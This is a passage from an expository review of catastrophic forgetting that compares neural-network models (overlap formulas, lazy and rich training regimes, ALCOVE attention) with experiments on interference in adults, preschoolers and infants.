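Each task has its own readout. Training on B leaves A's readout alone, but it moves the feature vectors that A's readout depends on. On average, one step changes φᵢ by

η × (average of e_B·fᵢ over task B) × w_B

so a feature moves only if its presence goes together with errors on the new task. What happens to an old feature depends on its role in B:

- A feature that never appears in B has fᵢ = 0 throughout, so it stays where it is. Weight decay is an exception, since it shrinks the vectors of unused features too.
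- A feature that means the same in both tasks largely keeps its direction, though its vector may grow longer.
- A feature that counts for an answer in A and against it in B moves a great deal.
- A feature that appears in B but is irrelevant there also moves, and nothing in the new task helps to keep it in place.

Learning to ignore a feature in a new task can change how an old task responds to it. Suppose stripes have the vector (1, 1), and task A's readout is (0.5, 0.5), so its output for stripes is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Stripes are irrelevant in task B, but B's readout starts at (1, 0), so it also outputs 1 and makes errors. If that readout stays fixed, training removes the part of the stripe vector that it picks up, leaving (0, 1). A's readout then outputs 0.5 instead of 1. If task B had a second fixed readout, at (0, 1), training would remove the rest of the vector. In general, with m hidden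 units and p readouts, there may be only m − p directions in which an irrelevant feature affects no readout. Masip and colleagues confirmed in simulations that more readouts cause more forgetting.

Loss of this kind comes in two forms. If a vector has only turned or changed length, a new readout may still recover the feature. If it has moved too close to other vectors, or faded among them, no linear readout can recover it cleanly. Masip and colleagues measure this with a feature's allocated capacity,

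Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, each has a capacity of 1. At an angle of 60°, each has 0.8, and if one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5.

The simulations used 80 features, a hidden layer of 20 units and five tasks in sequence. On a scale where 1 is complete loss, forgetting was close to zero when the tasks had no features in common. When all features appeared in every task, forgetting was 0.33 if the features had opposite meanings in the old and new tasks, 0.36 if the old features were irrelevant to the new task, and still 0.21 if the meanings were identical. In that last case the features were almost perfectly intact, but their vectors had grown longer, so the old readout overshot, much as the single unit went from 1 to 1.25.

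These results show that an irrelevant feature can be as damaging as a contradictory one. However, the features that became irrelevant in the new task were ones that had mattered in the old task. A child who sees toys with new hats still needs the stripes, and under the update formula, the stripes have some protection as long as they keep predicting the answer.

Adding layers to the encoder made forgetting worse, and deeper networks forgot even when the tasks shared no features. Masip and colleagues also traced features in a small image network, a Vision Transformer, as it learned five pairs of photograph classes in turn. The features of such a network are not known in advance, so the researchers estimated them with a second network trained to split the hidden activity into separate parts. The most important features of each task remained active in later tasks, but their effect on the answer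 changed and their vectors in the last layers shrank. Several of these features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass.

Realigning the readout with the features recovered accuracy on the first task but had little effect on the others, so most of the loss came from features fading, though features in earlier layers gained capacity. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) had also found that the damage was concentrated near the output. Resetting and retraining only the top few stages of an image network brought back its performance on the old task.

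### Why moderately similar tasks can do the most damage

If forgetting depends on error multiplied by overlap, it need not rise or fall steadily with the similarity between tasks. A very similar new task produces few errors, and a very different one may have little overlap with the old task. A moderately similar task can have enough error and overlap to cause serious forgetting.

In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) worked out how this happens in a small network. They trained a "student" network with two hidden units on two tasks, one after the other. For each task, a different "teacher" network with one hidden unit supplied the correct answers. The student had separate output weights for each task, so it could learn both perfectly by using one hidden unit for each.

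By the end of the first task, one of the student's units matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. What the student did next depended on V, the similarity between the two teachers' weights. With identical teachers (V = 1), it kept using the same unit, whose weights changed briefly and then returned to their old values. With unrelated teachers (V = 0), it began using the idle unit and left the trained one nearly intact. At intermediate similarity, it partly reused the trained unit and partly activated the idle one. Because the trained unit was already partly useful for the new task, training adjusted it, which made it worse at the old task. The paper's title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

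A rough calculation shows why the peak falls in the middle. Suppose the tendency to reuse the old unit is proportional to V, and the damage caused by reusing it is proportional to 1 − V. The overall damage is then proportional to V(1 − V), which is zero at V = 0 and V = 1 and largest at V = 0.5. In simulations, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found support for both trends, though not for these exact proportions. They also found that networks trained on mixtures of clothing images relied more on the same hidden units when the second task was more like the first.

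Other experiments fit this account. When Bell and Lawrence varied the distance between two striped-pattern tasks, forgetting was most common at an intermediate distance. At a fixed distance, moving the category boundary again did more harm than changing the irrelevant tilt of the stripes.

Newer work shows that the pattern does not always hold. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the last task in a sequence shared fewer classes with the first. This is likely because each shared class also gives the network more practice on the old task. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) also reports that forgetting rose steadily as the second task changed from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. A task halfway between the two caused much less forgetting than the reversed one.

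The overlap formula helps to reconcile this result with the earlier ones. A reversed task combines full overlap with the largest possible error, so a scale that runs from identical to reversed tasks never reaches the low overlap at which the student network was safe from forgetting. Inputs, answers and internal representations can each vary in similarity separately, so the claim that "similar tasks interfere more" is unclear unless we know which of the three is similar.

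*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that task similarity and task complexity act together to affect forgetting in networks that learn from rewards. In some of its comparisons, the most similar tasks caused about twice as much forgetting as slightly less similar ones. Other comparisons showed no effect of similarity.

People can also find similar tasks harder to keep apart. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 54 adults to predict whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the strength of a sun symbol and a water symbol. For the other, it depended on the seed's position on a map. Every trial showed all of this information, so participants had to ignore the half that was irrelevant to the current seed. For half the participants, the two tasks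 had the same underlying structure, which the researchers expected to help.

Sharing a structure made the two tasks harder to learn. During training, participants whose tasks had the same structure were correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for those whose tasks had different structures. In a later test the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and both groups did equally well on new cases. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggested that overlapping brain activity caused the interference. In the same-structure group, corresponding items from the two tasks produced similar activity at first, but the patterns became more distinct with practice. A neural network also needed more training to separate tasks with the same structure. Because participants alternated between the tasks during training, the experiment shows interference during learning but does not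 show that people lose a rule they have already mastered.

A signal that identifies the current task can reduce this interference. In simulations reported in *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* by Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026), networks learned two tasks and then two more that recombined parts of the first two. Afterwards, a plain network scored 67.8% on the original tasks, while one that used the task signal to filter its features scored 88.5%.

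### The same plants for people and networks

Researchers can use the seasonal plant task to compare how similarity between rules affects people and networks. Holton and colleagues recruited 305 adults aged 18 to 40 online and assigned them to three groups. Rule A was the angle between summer and winter positions for the original six plants, and rule B was the angle for the six new ones. The two rules were identical in the "same" group (103 people), 30° apart in the "near" group (101) and 180° apart in the "far" group (101).

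Each person had a matching network, which was trained on that person's schedule with each phase repeated 100 times because networks learn more slowly than people. The networks had 12 inputs (one for each plant), 50 hidden units and four outputs for the coordinates of the summer and winter positions.

Only one input is active at a time, so the input lists of any two plants have a dot product of zero. By the overlap formula, a network without a hidden layer could neither carry rule A over to the new plants nor forget it because of them. Any overlap has to arise in the hidden layer, where how much a correction for a new plant disturbs the network's answer for an old one depends on the dot product of the two plants' activity patterns.

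The far rule, which differs from rule A by 180°, is unrelated to rule A in the sense of the student–teacher experiments, even though it looks like the opposite rule on the dial. Turning a position through 180° reverses the sign of both coordinates, so the winter coordinates under the far rule are the negatives of those under rule A. For two plants, one from each task, the summer and winter parts of the dot product between their correct outputs cancel, so the dot product is zero whatever their summer positions. If the plants have the same summer position and the rules differ by an angle d, the outputs overlap by (1 + cos d)/2 of the maximum, which is 1 for the same rule, 0.93 for a 30° difference and 0 for 180°.

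In the near group, the networks' hidden layers represented the new plants in the same two-dimensional plane as the old ones (an angle of 0°). These networks learned the new rule quickly by adjusting their existing representations. In the far group, learning stalled at first. The number of dimensions in use then doubled, and the new plants ended up in a separate plane at 90° to the old one.

At the retest, the near-group networks applied rule B to the original plants throughout. They had completely forgotten rule A, although the two rules differed by only 30°. The far-group networks went back to rule A without interference.

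People showed the same ordering, but more weakly. Holton and colleagues measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy from the last round of old plants to the first round of new ones. People in the same and near groups lost much less accuracy at the switch than those in the far group. The far group's transfer was 1.33 standard deviations below the same group's and 0.93 below the near group's.

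To measure interference, the researchers excluded the 28 people in the near and far groups who had never adopted rule B, since an unlearned rule cannot displace another. Of those who remained, the 80 people in the near group used rule B more at the retest than the 94 in the far group. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance, and the effect appeared in both an initial sample and a replication.

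Many people in the near group still returned to rule A without trouble, while all the networks trained in the standard way switched to rule B.

### Lumpers, splitters and two ways to train a network

The near group's average combines two kinds of learner. At the retest, 38 people mostly followed rule B and 42 mostly followed rule A, with few in between. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. They suspected that lumpers had treated all the plants as cases of one rule, whereas splitters had memorised each plant individually.

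Changing the size of the network's initial weights reproduced both patterns. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the two outcomes as a rich regime, in which a network learns features suited to the task, and a lazy regime, in which it learns without changing its internal features. According to the paper, this division is too simple because networks in the rich regime can learn in many different ways.

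In the plant task, large initial weights give each plant its own random pattern across the 50 hidden units. Two patterns typically overlap by only about 14% of the maximum. The network can leave these patterns as they are and learn the positions by adjusting its output weights, so learning one plant has little effect on another. This protects what the network learned about old plants, but it also means that learning the other plants helps little with a plant that had no winter feedback. With tiny initial weights, the hidden patterns grow during training and take on the structure of the task. The network then applies one rule to all plants, so any later change to the rule affects all of them.

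In the table, an accuracy of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would produce.

| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the switch to new plants | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on the winter position never revealed | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on memorised summer positions | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
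| Recall of which half of the study a plant came from | 90.2% | 75.5% | – | – |

Lumpers had learned the first rule better than splitters, but they were the ones who lost it. Greater effort does not explain their advantage, since they were worse than splitters at remembering summer positions and when they had first seen a plant. At the retest, lumpers answered more consistently than splitters, but their answers centred on the wrong rule. A single distribution of answers shifted to rule B best described their errors. Errors in the far group looked more like occasional swaps between two rules that people still knew.

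At the retest, the rich networks put all their weight on rule B, while the lazy networks put only 0.20 of theirs on it. The angle between the planes for old and new plants was 0.5° in rich networks and 75° in lazy ones. Holton and colleagues also simulated networks with replay, protected weights or separate modules, but the lazy networks resembled the splitters most closely.

Graldi and colleagues studied the same contrast in larger image networks, using a setting that runs from 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). As they increased it, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply. Very lazy networks forgot little but learned each task less well, and overall performance was best at about 0.1. When the tasks were more alike, the threshold and the best setting were both higher. With many classes in each task, raising the setting beyond a certain point reduced forgetting, apparently because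 the features learned in the first task also worked for later tasks and needed little change.

In these experiments, additional hidden units reduced forgetting only in networks training in the lazy regime. A difference in regime may therefore partly explain why Ratcliff's results on network size conflict with those of Hewson and colleagues.

People and networks behaved similarly, but nobody recorded the participants' brains, and people have no known counterpart to the size of a network's initial weights. It is also unclear whether a lumper in this task would be one in another task, or in a later session of the same task. The networks were very small, and the main ones were linear, meaning that each layer only multiplied its inputs by weights and added them up. The main effects also held in a simple nonlinear network, but Holton and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

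The participants were adults, and overlap may do more damage in preschoolers. More importantly, the near and far groups learned a changed rule rather than the old rule with an irrelevant feature added. The "same" group is closer to the added-information case, because its new plants had no bearing on the rule. Its members answered much as they had at the end of their first training, so six unfamiliar plants did not by themselves disrupt what they had learned. But unlike the bright paint, which competed with the stripes, no feature of those plants competed with the rule as a predictor of the winter position.

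## How infants and young children lose what they have learned

In the plant task, some adults lost a rule when they learned a new one that overlapped with it. Kevin Darby and Vladimir Sloutsky tested whether overlap harms preschoolers more. In *The cost of learning*, they put five-year-olds and adults through the same A–B–A schedule, and the children came much closer than the adults to the catastrophic forgetting seen in networks.

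### Pairs that change partners

On each trial, a child saw two pictures on a touchscreen, such as a turtle and a baseball cap, and chose between two characters, Winnie the Pooh and Mickey Mouse. The pictures then moved behind a screen and came out beside the correct character, and a high tone played if the child had chosen correctly or a low tone if not. Nothing about the pictures suggested which character was correct, so the children had to memorize each association rather than learn a rule that would cover new cases.

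Each phase taught four pairs over 40 trials, with a one-minute break before the next phase. Phases 1 and 3 used the same pairs and answers, while phase 2 used a different set. In each set, two pairs were unique, meaning their objects appeared only in that set. The other two were recombined, meaning both sets used the same objects but paired them differently. For example, the turtle and cap might be one pair in phase 1 and the boat and lamp another, with both pairs going to Pooh. In phase 2, the turtle would be paired with the boat and the cap with the lamp, and both new pairs would go to Mickey.

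This design makes a learner that judges objects one at a time lose what it learned first. An example is the single-unit network from the overlap formula, with one input for each object and a target of +1 for Pooh and −1 for Mickey. Phase 1 raises all four weights to 0.5, so the turtle and cap together give 1. In phase 2 the turtle and boat also give 1, but their target is now −1, so the error is −2. The turtle–boat pair shares half its objects with the turtle–cap pair, so learning it lowers the output for the turtle and cap by 1. Learning the cap and lamp lowers that output by another 1, to −1, which is the opposite of the right answer.

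No set of weights can give the right answers in both phases, because the answers in phase 1 require the four weights to add up to 2 and those in phase 2 require them to add up to −2. The unique pairs avoid this conflict because they share no objects with the new ones. A learner that stores each pair as a whole also avoids it, since the turtle and cap never go to Mickey together. The recombined pairs therefore competed with the old ones rather than being merely irrelevant, at least for a learner who attended to single objects.

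Darby and Sloutsky wanted to study the loss of material that people had learned, so they excluded anyone who failed to exceed 70% accuracy on either kind of pair in phase 1. This removed three children and four adults from experiment 1, leaving 25 children (average age 5.3 years) and 24 adults. The results apply to children who had learned the first set fairly well, and slower learners might behave differently.

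To measure retroactive interference, the researchers compared accuracy in the last block of phase 1 with accuracy in the first block of phase 3. Fatigue and ordinary fading of memory should affect both kinds of pair, so the researchers looked for a larger drop on the recombined pairs than on the unique ones. The table gives the test of that difference. Partial η² ranges from 0 to 1 and is the proportion of variation the difference explains, excluding variation due to other effects in the analysis.

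| Experiment | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1: background changes between phases | F(1,24) = 32.87, partial η² = 0.58 | No reliable difference (p = 0.62) |
| 2: background stays the same | F(1,22) = 18.68, partial η² = 0.46 | F(1,32) = 7.73, partial η² = 0.20 |

In experiment 1, the children's accuracy fell steeply on the recombined pairs but held up on the unique pairs. Children also started phase 3 with less improvement over their starting accuracy in phase 1 on the recombined pairs than on the unique pairs. Adults started phase 3 more accurate than they had started phase 1 on both kinds of pair. Their accuracy had dropped somewhat since the end of phase 1, but it dropped similarly for both kinds, so the cause could be either mild interference or simple fading of memory.

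At the start of phase 2, having learned the first set made the recombined pairs harder than the unique ones, and this proactive interference did not differ reliably between children and adults. Children were, however, worse than adults at getting back to the old material afterwards.

In experiment 1, the background and the screen changed colour between phases 1 and 2 and changed back for phase 3, so an attentive learner could tell which set applied. Experiment 2 removed this clue by keeping the colours the same throughout. The 33 adults then also lost more of the recombined pairs than of the unique ones, and significantly more than the adults in experiment 1 had. The 23 children showed no significant change from experiment 1. Apparently the adults had used the background to keep the two sets apart and the children had not, although the children's interference was already so large that it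 may have had little room to grow.

### Testing three explanations

One theory, which Darby and Sloutsky take from the psychologist John Wixted, is that forgetting results from disrupted consolidation. New memories first depend on the hippocampus and gradually come to depend on the cortex instead. Until this consolidation is complete, any effortful learning can disrupt them. But every block mixed unique and recombined pairs, so both kinds were equally recent and were followed by the same effort. If disrupted consolidation fully explained the forgetting, the children should have lost both kinds.

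Consolidation may still matter over longer periods. The phases were only about a minute apart, which left little time for consolidation. *When Delays Improve Memory* reports an experiment in which a 48-hour delay eliminated interference in preschoolers.

Michael Anderson and colleagues proposed that forgetting is a side effect of retrieval. By this account, to answer "Mickey" when the turtle appears in phase 2, a learner has to suppress the stronger answer, "Pooh", which then becomes harder to retrieve. Adults are better than children at suppressing a habitual response, so they should have had less trouble with the second set and forgotten more of the first. But the two age groups had about the same trouble with the second set, and the children forgot more of the first.

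The explanation that fits best is memory binding, the linking of several elements of an experience into a single memory. A learner who binds the turtle, the cap, Pooh and the dark background forms a memory that shares little with the one formed in phase 2, whereas a learner who stores only "turtle, Pooh" will soon have to store the conflicting pair "turtle, Mickey" as well. Earlier work found that young children have difficulty forming these more complex memories. This would explain both the age difference and the adults' greater losses when the background no longer changed.

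Darby and Sloutsky called this account inconclusive in 2014. The following year they added a third experiment, in which adults who had encoded the repeated pairs better during training showed less interference. This result supports the account, but people who encode well may also differ in other ways that protect their memories.

### What five-year-olds fail to bind

*Don't forget to bind* describes a more direct test. Children and adults learned two sets of associations, then saw part of an association and were asked to identify the whole. Children were substantially worse at this than adults and more prone to interference. Individuals' ability to bind predicted how much interference they suffered.

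Wang, Gao and Sloutsky (2023), in *Examination of Developmental Changes in Complexity of Memory Structures*, looked at which links are missing. Their example is a child who sees a toy armadillo in a box in one room and later in a chest in another. If she links the armadillo only to the box and to the chest, the two memories compete whenever she thinks of the armadillo. If she also links each container to its room, which is called three-way binding, the two memories are distinct.

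The 17 five-year-olds and 26 adults in the study learned which coloured shapes belonged to Mickey and which to Pooh. In one set, for instance, a blue circle and a yellow star belonged to Mickey, and in the other a blue star belonged to Pooh. In the test, participants saw Mickey with a patch of blue and had to choose which of five shapes completed the combination.

The circle was correct. The star was a tempting error because it had appeared with blue and with Mickey, but never with both together, so only three-way binding could rule it out. The square had appeared with Mickey but never in blue, so a learner could reject it with a simple link between colour and shape. Another option was a shape that had never appeared in training.

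On these overlapping trials, the children's odds of picking the star rather than the circle were 1.8 times the adults' odds (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.25), which is weak evidence for a difference in three-way binding. The gap was wider for errors that a simpler memory should have prevented. The children's odds were 3.9 times the adults' for choosing a shape like the square, and 6.7 times for choosing a shape they had never seen. The five-year-olds in this task therefore had fewer simple links, as well as fewer complex ones, than the adults.

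Wang and colleagues also gave everyone a second round of training on both sets, to see whether the children just needed more time. The children's choices in the binding test did not improve. The researchers conclude that immature memory, rather than too little learning, causes the difficulty. But 17 children are too few to settle this, because the confidence interval for their tendency to choose the star includes both a large improvement and a clear worsening. In the second round of training, accuracy rose on the unique items and fell on the overlapping ones, a pattern that seemed to come mainly from the children. Repeating both sets may therefore have confused them further.

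Interference from other items on the same list seems to decline rapidly with age. *Sources of Interference in Memory across Development* found this by using a computational model to separate sources of interference in 103 children aged 4 to 5, 82 aged 7 to 8, and 70 adults.

### New cards on a familiar map

The recombined pairs required new answers to familiar objects, so they cannot show what happens when new information leaves the old answers unchanged. Woodbury, Duan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Related memories exhibit interference during learning in adults*. They tested 59 young adults and 161 children aged 3.9 to 16.5. Most of the children were between 6 and 9.

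Participants searched for pictures of everyday objects under face-down cards on a tablet. Each arrangement of cards was a "map" with its own background colour, and every object stayed under the same card. Participants learned two maps, repeating each until they found every object on the first tap in two rounds in a row. Adults had 12 cards per map and children had 8, which made the two groups learn at similar rates.

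Children then learned six new cards and adults eight, placed among the old cards on one of these maps. The old cards remained visible but were greyed out and could not be tapped. For comparison, participants also learned the same number of new cards on an unfamiliar map. In a surprise test, they then had one attempt to find each object on the two original maps, with only the original cards showing.

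Adults learned the new locations more slowly on the familiar map than on the unfamiliar one. Woodbury and colleagues had expected the reverse, because in earlier studies practising a map over several days had helped people learn new places on it. Children learned at nearly the same rate on both maps.

In the surprise test, the difference between the age groups reversed. Adults remembered both original maps about equally well, but children were less accurate on the map that had gained cards, even though none of its old objects had moved. Their odds of a correct answer were about 40% lower on that map than on the other. A child who would find 85% of the objects on the other map would find about 77% on this one.

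The children's loss was far from catastrophic. They found 83% of the objects overall, and adults found 92%. It probably helped that the children had learned the maps perfectly before any new cards appeared, and that they could keep every old location while adding the new ones. In Darby and Sloutsky's task, a child who had learned "turtle, Pooh" had to give that up or learn something more complicated. The comparison suggests that related new information can harm a child's memory even when it doesn't contradict what the child has learned, but does much more harm when it does.

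Woodbury and colleagues suggest that adults recall the old map while learning new places on it. This would slow them down but also give them a chance to sort out which card belongs to which stage. Children may not recall the old map at that point, and so have to deal with the confusion at the test. If so, people who slow down more while learning should forget less afterwards, but the researchers found no such relationship in either age group.

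They also considered whether children had suppressed their memories of the old map while learning the new cards. Suppression should have taken effort and slowed the children down, but they did not slow down.

The evidence on learning speed is weaker than that from the memory test. The 95% interval for the age difference in slowing included zero, although the researchers found the difference significant in their own test. Few of the children were under 6, so the results provide little evidence about the age group that Darby and Sloutsky studied.

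The findings on proactive interference also differ. Darby and Sloutsky found it in both children and adults, probably because their second set contradicted the first. A child who automatically answered "Pooh" to the turtle made mistakes in phase 2 without deliberately recalling phase 1. On the card map, by contrast, a learner who did not think about the old cards had nothing to unlearn.

### An unrelated task before the test

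In *Nonspecific Retroactive Interference in Children and Adults*, Fatania and Mercer (2017) filled the interval between learning and recall with activity unrelated to the material. They showed 59 children aged 6 and 7 and 60 adults a list of 20 words for two minutes. Five minutes later, everyone had two minutes to write down as many words as they could. Each person did this twice with different lists, once after sitting quietly and once after working on spot-the-difference puzzles, which required sustained attention but no new verbal learning.

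The children recalled about 5.5 words after sitting quietly and two fewer after the puzzles, a loss of more than a third. Adults recalled about 8.7 words after sitting quietly and only 0.65 fewer after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So new material can impair memory in children of this age even when it doesn't resemble the old material.

In a second experiment, 19 other children had five minutes to study the words and five to recall them. They recalled 7.9 words after sitting quietly and 7.3 after puzzles, which was not a reliable difference. Fatania and Mercer think the longer study time explains why the puzzles made no reliable difference, since the children rarely used all their recall time. But the words were also chosen to be easier to spell, and the children came from another school.

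To rule out that the second group simply had better memories, the researchers compared it with the top third of the first group. These 19 children had scored about as well as the second group after sitting quietly, but fell from about 8.9 words to about 4.6 after the puzzles. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the puzzles, because children picked for a high score on one list got that score partly by luck and would be expected to do worse on another list even without puzzles.

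The puzzles may also have harmed recall without damaging any memory. The children knew that a test was coming and could repeat the words to themselves while sitting quietly, but the puzzles may have stopped them from doing so. Fatania and Mercer cite indirect evidence that children can still rehearse words during visual tasks, but they do not rule out this explanation. They also consider the consolidation account, which did poorly in Darby and Sloutsky's experiments. On this account, the longer study time might have made the memories stable enough to survive the puzzles.

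An easier task between learning and testing did not cause forgetting. In a 2013 experiment by Darby and Sloutsky, children and adults learned pairs of objects and then predicted the direction of arrows emerging from behind a screen. Both groups got more than 90% of the arrows right, and their performance on the pairs improved at the final test. Fatania and Mercer suspect that unrelated activity causes forgetting only when it takes effort.

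Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the children in *The cost of learning* still remembered the unique pairs after a full phase of demanding new learning. How well the material was learned probably matters too. By the end of phase 1, the children had seen each pair ten times with feedback, and at the test they only had to choose between two characters. The children given the word list met it once, briefly, and had to recall the words without help. A mastered rule is more like the practised pairs, so an unrelated activity is unlikely to erase it.

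Practice protects memory less well against similar material. Fatania and Mercer describe a study by Lee and Bussey (2001), in which children aged 4 and 7 played a game of matching clothes and fruit to rooms in a toy house. Some later played a nearly identical game with different fruit. Three weeks after that, they remembered less of the first game than children who had not played the second. Playing the first game three times instead of once improved memory overall, but it did not protect that memory from the effect of the second game.

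### Cats, dogs and the order of learning

Experiments with infants have to rely on where they look and for how long. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not recognise, so renewed interest in a familiar picture suggests that they have forgotten it. In the 1970s, researchers used this method in A–B–A experiments, showing infants one picture until their interest faded, doing the same with another, and then bringing back the first. In some studies infants looked at the first picture as if it were new, and in others they did not. The only firm conclusions were that infants had to take in the second picture for it to interfere, and that interference depended on how similar the two pictures were.

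Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002), in *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds’ sequential category learning*, studied this question with categories instead of single pictures. The infants had to respond to cats and dogs they had not seen before, so the categories are closer to a rule than the arbitrary Pooh and Mickey pairs, although nobody taught the infants a correct response.

The researchers began with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs at its output. It had ten inputs, eight hidden units and ten outputs. The inputs were ten features measured from 18 cat and 18 dog photographs, including the length of the head, nose and legs and the distance between the eyes. The researchers used the network's error on a picture to represent how long an infant would look at it. They reasoned that an infant keeps looking until its internal picture of the animal matches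 what it sees, and that an unfamiliar animal requires more adjustment.

Each network was trained on 12 animals of one kind and then on four of the other. After 12 cats, the network's error was much higher for an unfamiliar dog than for an unfamiliar cat. After four dogs, most of this difference had disappeared, largely because training on dogs had damaged what the network had learned about cats and so raised its error on unfamiliar cats.

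Training in the opposite order caused no such damage. Networks trained on dogs had only slightly more error on an unfamiliar cat than on an unfamiliar dog. Training them on four cats then reduced the error on cats and left the error on dogs unchanged.

The order matters because the dogs varied more than the cats. Most of the cats' measurements fell within the normal range for dogs, but most dogs fell outside the normal range for cats. A network that has learned dogs processes a cat much like another dog, so the error is small and the weights barely change. When a network that has learned cats is then trained on dogs, the error is large, and correcting it changes weights that the network also uses for cats. As before, forgetting depends on the product of error and overlap, and only the error differs much between the two orders.

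Mareschal and colleagues then tested 48 infants with an average age of three and a half months. Half saw 12 cats, two at a time, in six trials of 15 seconds each. They then saw an unfamiliar cat beside an unfamiliar dog. Next they saw four dogs in two more trials, followed by another pair of unfamiliar animals. The other infants followed the same steps with cats and dogs swapped.

The table shows the percentage of looking time that infants spent on the kind of animal they had not seen in the first stage. 50% means no preference.

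| First stage | After the first 12 animals | After 4 animals of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 57.0% | 46.6% |
| Dogs | 51.8% | 44.7% |

Only the 57.0% differed reliably from 50%. Infants who had seen cats treated a dog as something new, but this preference disappeared once they had seen four dogs. Infants who had seen dogs never showed a reliable preference for either animal. An earlier theory had instead predicted that both groups would prefer the unfamiliar kind at the second test, because a second category would give infants something to contrast with the first and so sharpen the boundary between them.

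The results match the network's predictions, but they are weaker evidence of forgetting than they first appear. By the second test, dogs were no longer new to the cat-first infants, so they might have lost interest in an unfamiliar dog even if they remembered cats perfectly. The dog-first infants had no preference to lose, so looking times alone could not easily have shown whether they had forgotten anything about dogs. The main evidence for forgetting comes from the network, where researchers can measure the error on cats and dogs separately.

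The network result also depends on the choice of animals. Reuter (2001), in *Cats could be dogs, but dogs could not be cats*, rebuilt an earlier version of the model with the same measurements. In his networks, dogs again interfered with cats, but cats also interfered considerably with dogs. He reproduced the one-sided result only by selecting animals according to how similar they were. When he chose dogs that closely resembled the cats, the dogs also interfered little with the cats. He could not explain why his results differed from those of the earlier model. His networks used a higher learning rate and lacked the Fahlman offset, either of which might have contributed.

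Reuter then added an eleventh input, which recorded whether the animal barked or mewed. Learning about cats now clearly interfered with what had been learned about dogs. Every dog in the first stage had barked, so a mewing cat no longer resembled an ordinary dog, and the large error forced the weights to change. The added feature was relevant, since it separated the two kinds perfectly, but the result shows that a single new feature can remove the protection that similarity gave an old category, even when the animals are otherwise exactly the same.

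### A different use of the term

In research on infants' working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time, "catastrophic forgetting" instead means that infants who see too many objects behave as if they had lost track of the whole group. Infants of about one year will search a box for a missing object if they saw two or three hidden there. If they saw four identical objects hidden and got two back, they do not search for the rest. Adults who see too many objects still remember three or four of them.

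Zosh and Feigenson (2015), in *Array heterogeneity prevents catastrophic forgetting in infants*, found that 13-month-olds avoided this failure when the four objects looked different from one another. They kept searching after getting two objects back but stopped after getting three, which suggests that they remembered about three of the four. In these experiments, the loss comes from too many objects at once rather than from later learning displacing an earlier lesson.

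## How attention to irrelevant features affects children's rules

A child who sorts toys by their stripes has to remember which kind is good. The experiments with picture pairs and face-down cards mainly tested memory. But the child also has to look at the stripes and ignore the hats. Psychologists call this selective attention, which means giving weight to relevant features and filtering out the rest. Young children often show the opposite, distributed attention, in which they attend to all features equally.

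### Attention as a set of learned weights

Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes a network that gives each feature an adjustable amount of attention. The network stores every training example in a unit of its own. When a new item appears, each unit becomes active according to how closely the item matches the stored example:

activation = exp(−c · Σ αᵢ · |difference on feature i|)

Here αᵢ is the attention to feature i, the sum runs over all features, and c sets how quickly activation falls as the differences add up. An item identical to the stored one gives an activation of 1.

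Suppose c is 1 and a toy differs from a stored toy only in wearing a hat, which counts as a difference of 1. If α for hats is 0.1, the activation is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. If α is 1, the activation is exp(−1), or about 0.37. A learner who barely attends to hats therefore treats the toy as nearly the same as the stored one, while a learner who gives hats full attention treats it as mostly new.

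Association weights connect each unit to one output for each category, and the category with the larger output is the more likely response:

P(good) = exp(φ · good) / [exp(φ · good) + exp(φ · bad)]

In this formula, "good" and "bad" stand for the two outputs, and φ sets how strongly the response depends on the difference between them.

Training adjusts both the association weights and the attention weights by gradient steps. Attention gradually grows for features that distinguish the categories and shrinks for features that do not. In one of Kruschke's simulations, most examples followed a rule based on a single feature, but two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other examples. The network was better at the exceptions at first, because frequent examples build associations faster. Once it had formed some associations, attention moved away from the irrelevant feature, and the network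 became better at the examples that followed the rule.

### What an added hat does to a stored rule

Suppose the network has stored two toys, a striped one that is good and a plain one that is bad. Attention to stripes is 1, and training has set the output for the correct category to 1 and the other to 0. With φ = 3, the network classifies the striped toy as good 95% of the time.

Adding a hat to the striped toy shrinks both activations by the same factor, because neither stored toy has a hat. Both outputs shrink by that factor too, so the correct answer becomes less likely, but never less likely than the wrong one. When the hat is removed, accuracy returns to 95%, because nothing in the network has changed.

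Changes in attention can also do lasting harm. Suppose the network then learns a new task in which only hats matter, and its attention to stripes falls to 0.1. It now barely distinguishes the two original toys and gets the striped one right only 61% of the time, even if the association weights for both toys are unchanged.

| Test toy | Attention to stripes | Attention to hats | Chance of a correct answer |
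|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, no hat | 1 | any | 95% |
| Striped, with hat | 1 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Striped, with hat | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Striped, no hat, after the task with hats | 0.1 | any | 61% |

Raising attention to stripes back to 1 would immediately restore the old accuracy, even though the drop to 61% would look like forgetting in an A–B–A experiment.

### Why Kruschke expected less forgetting

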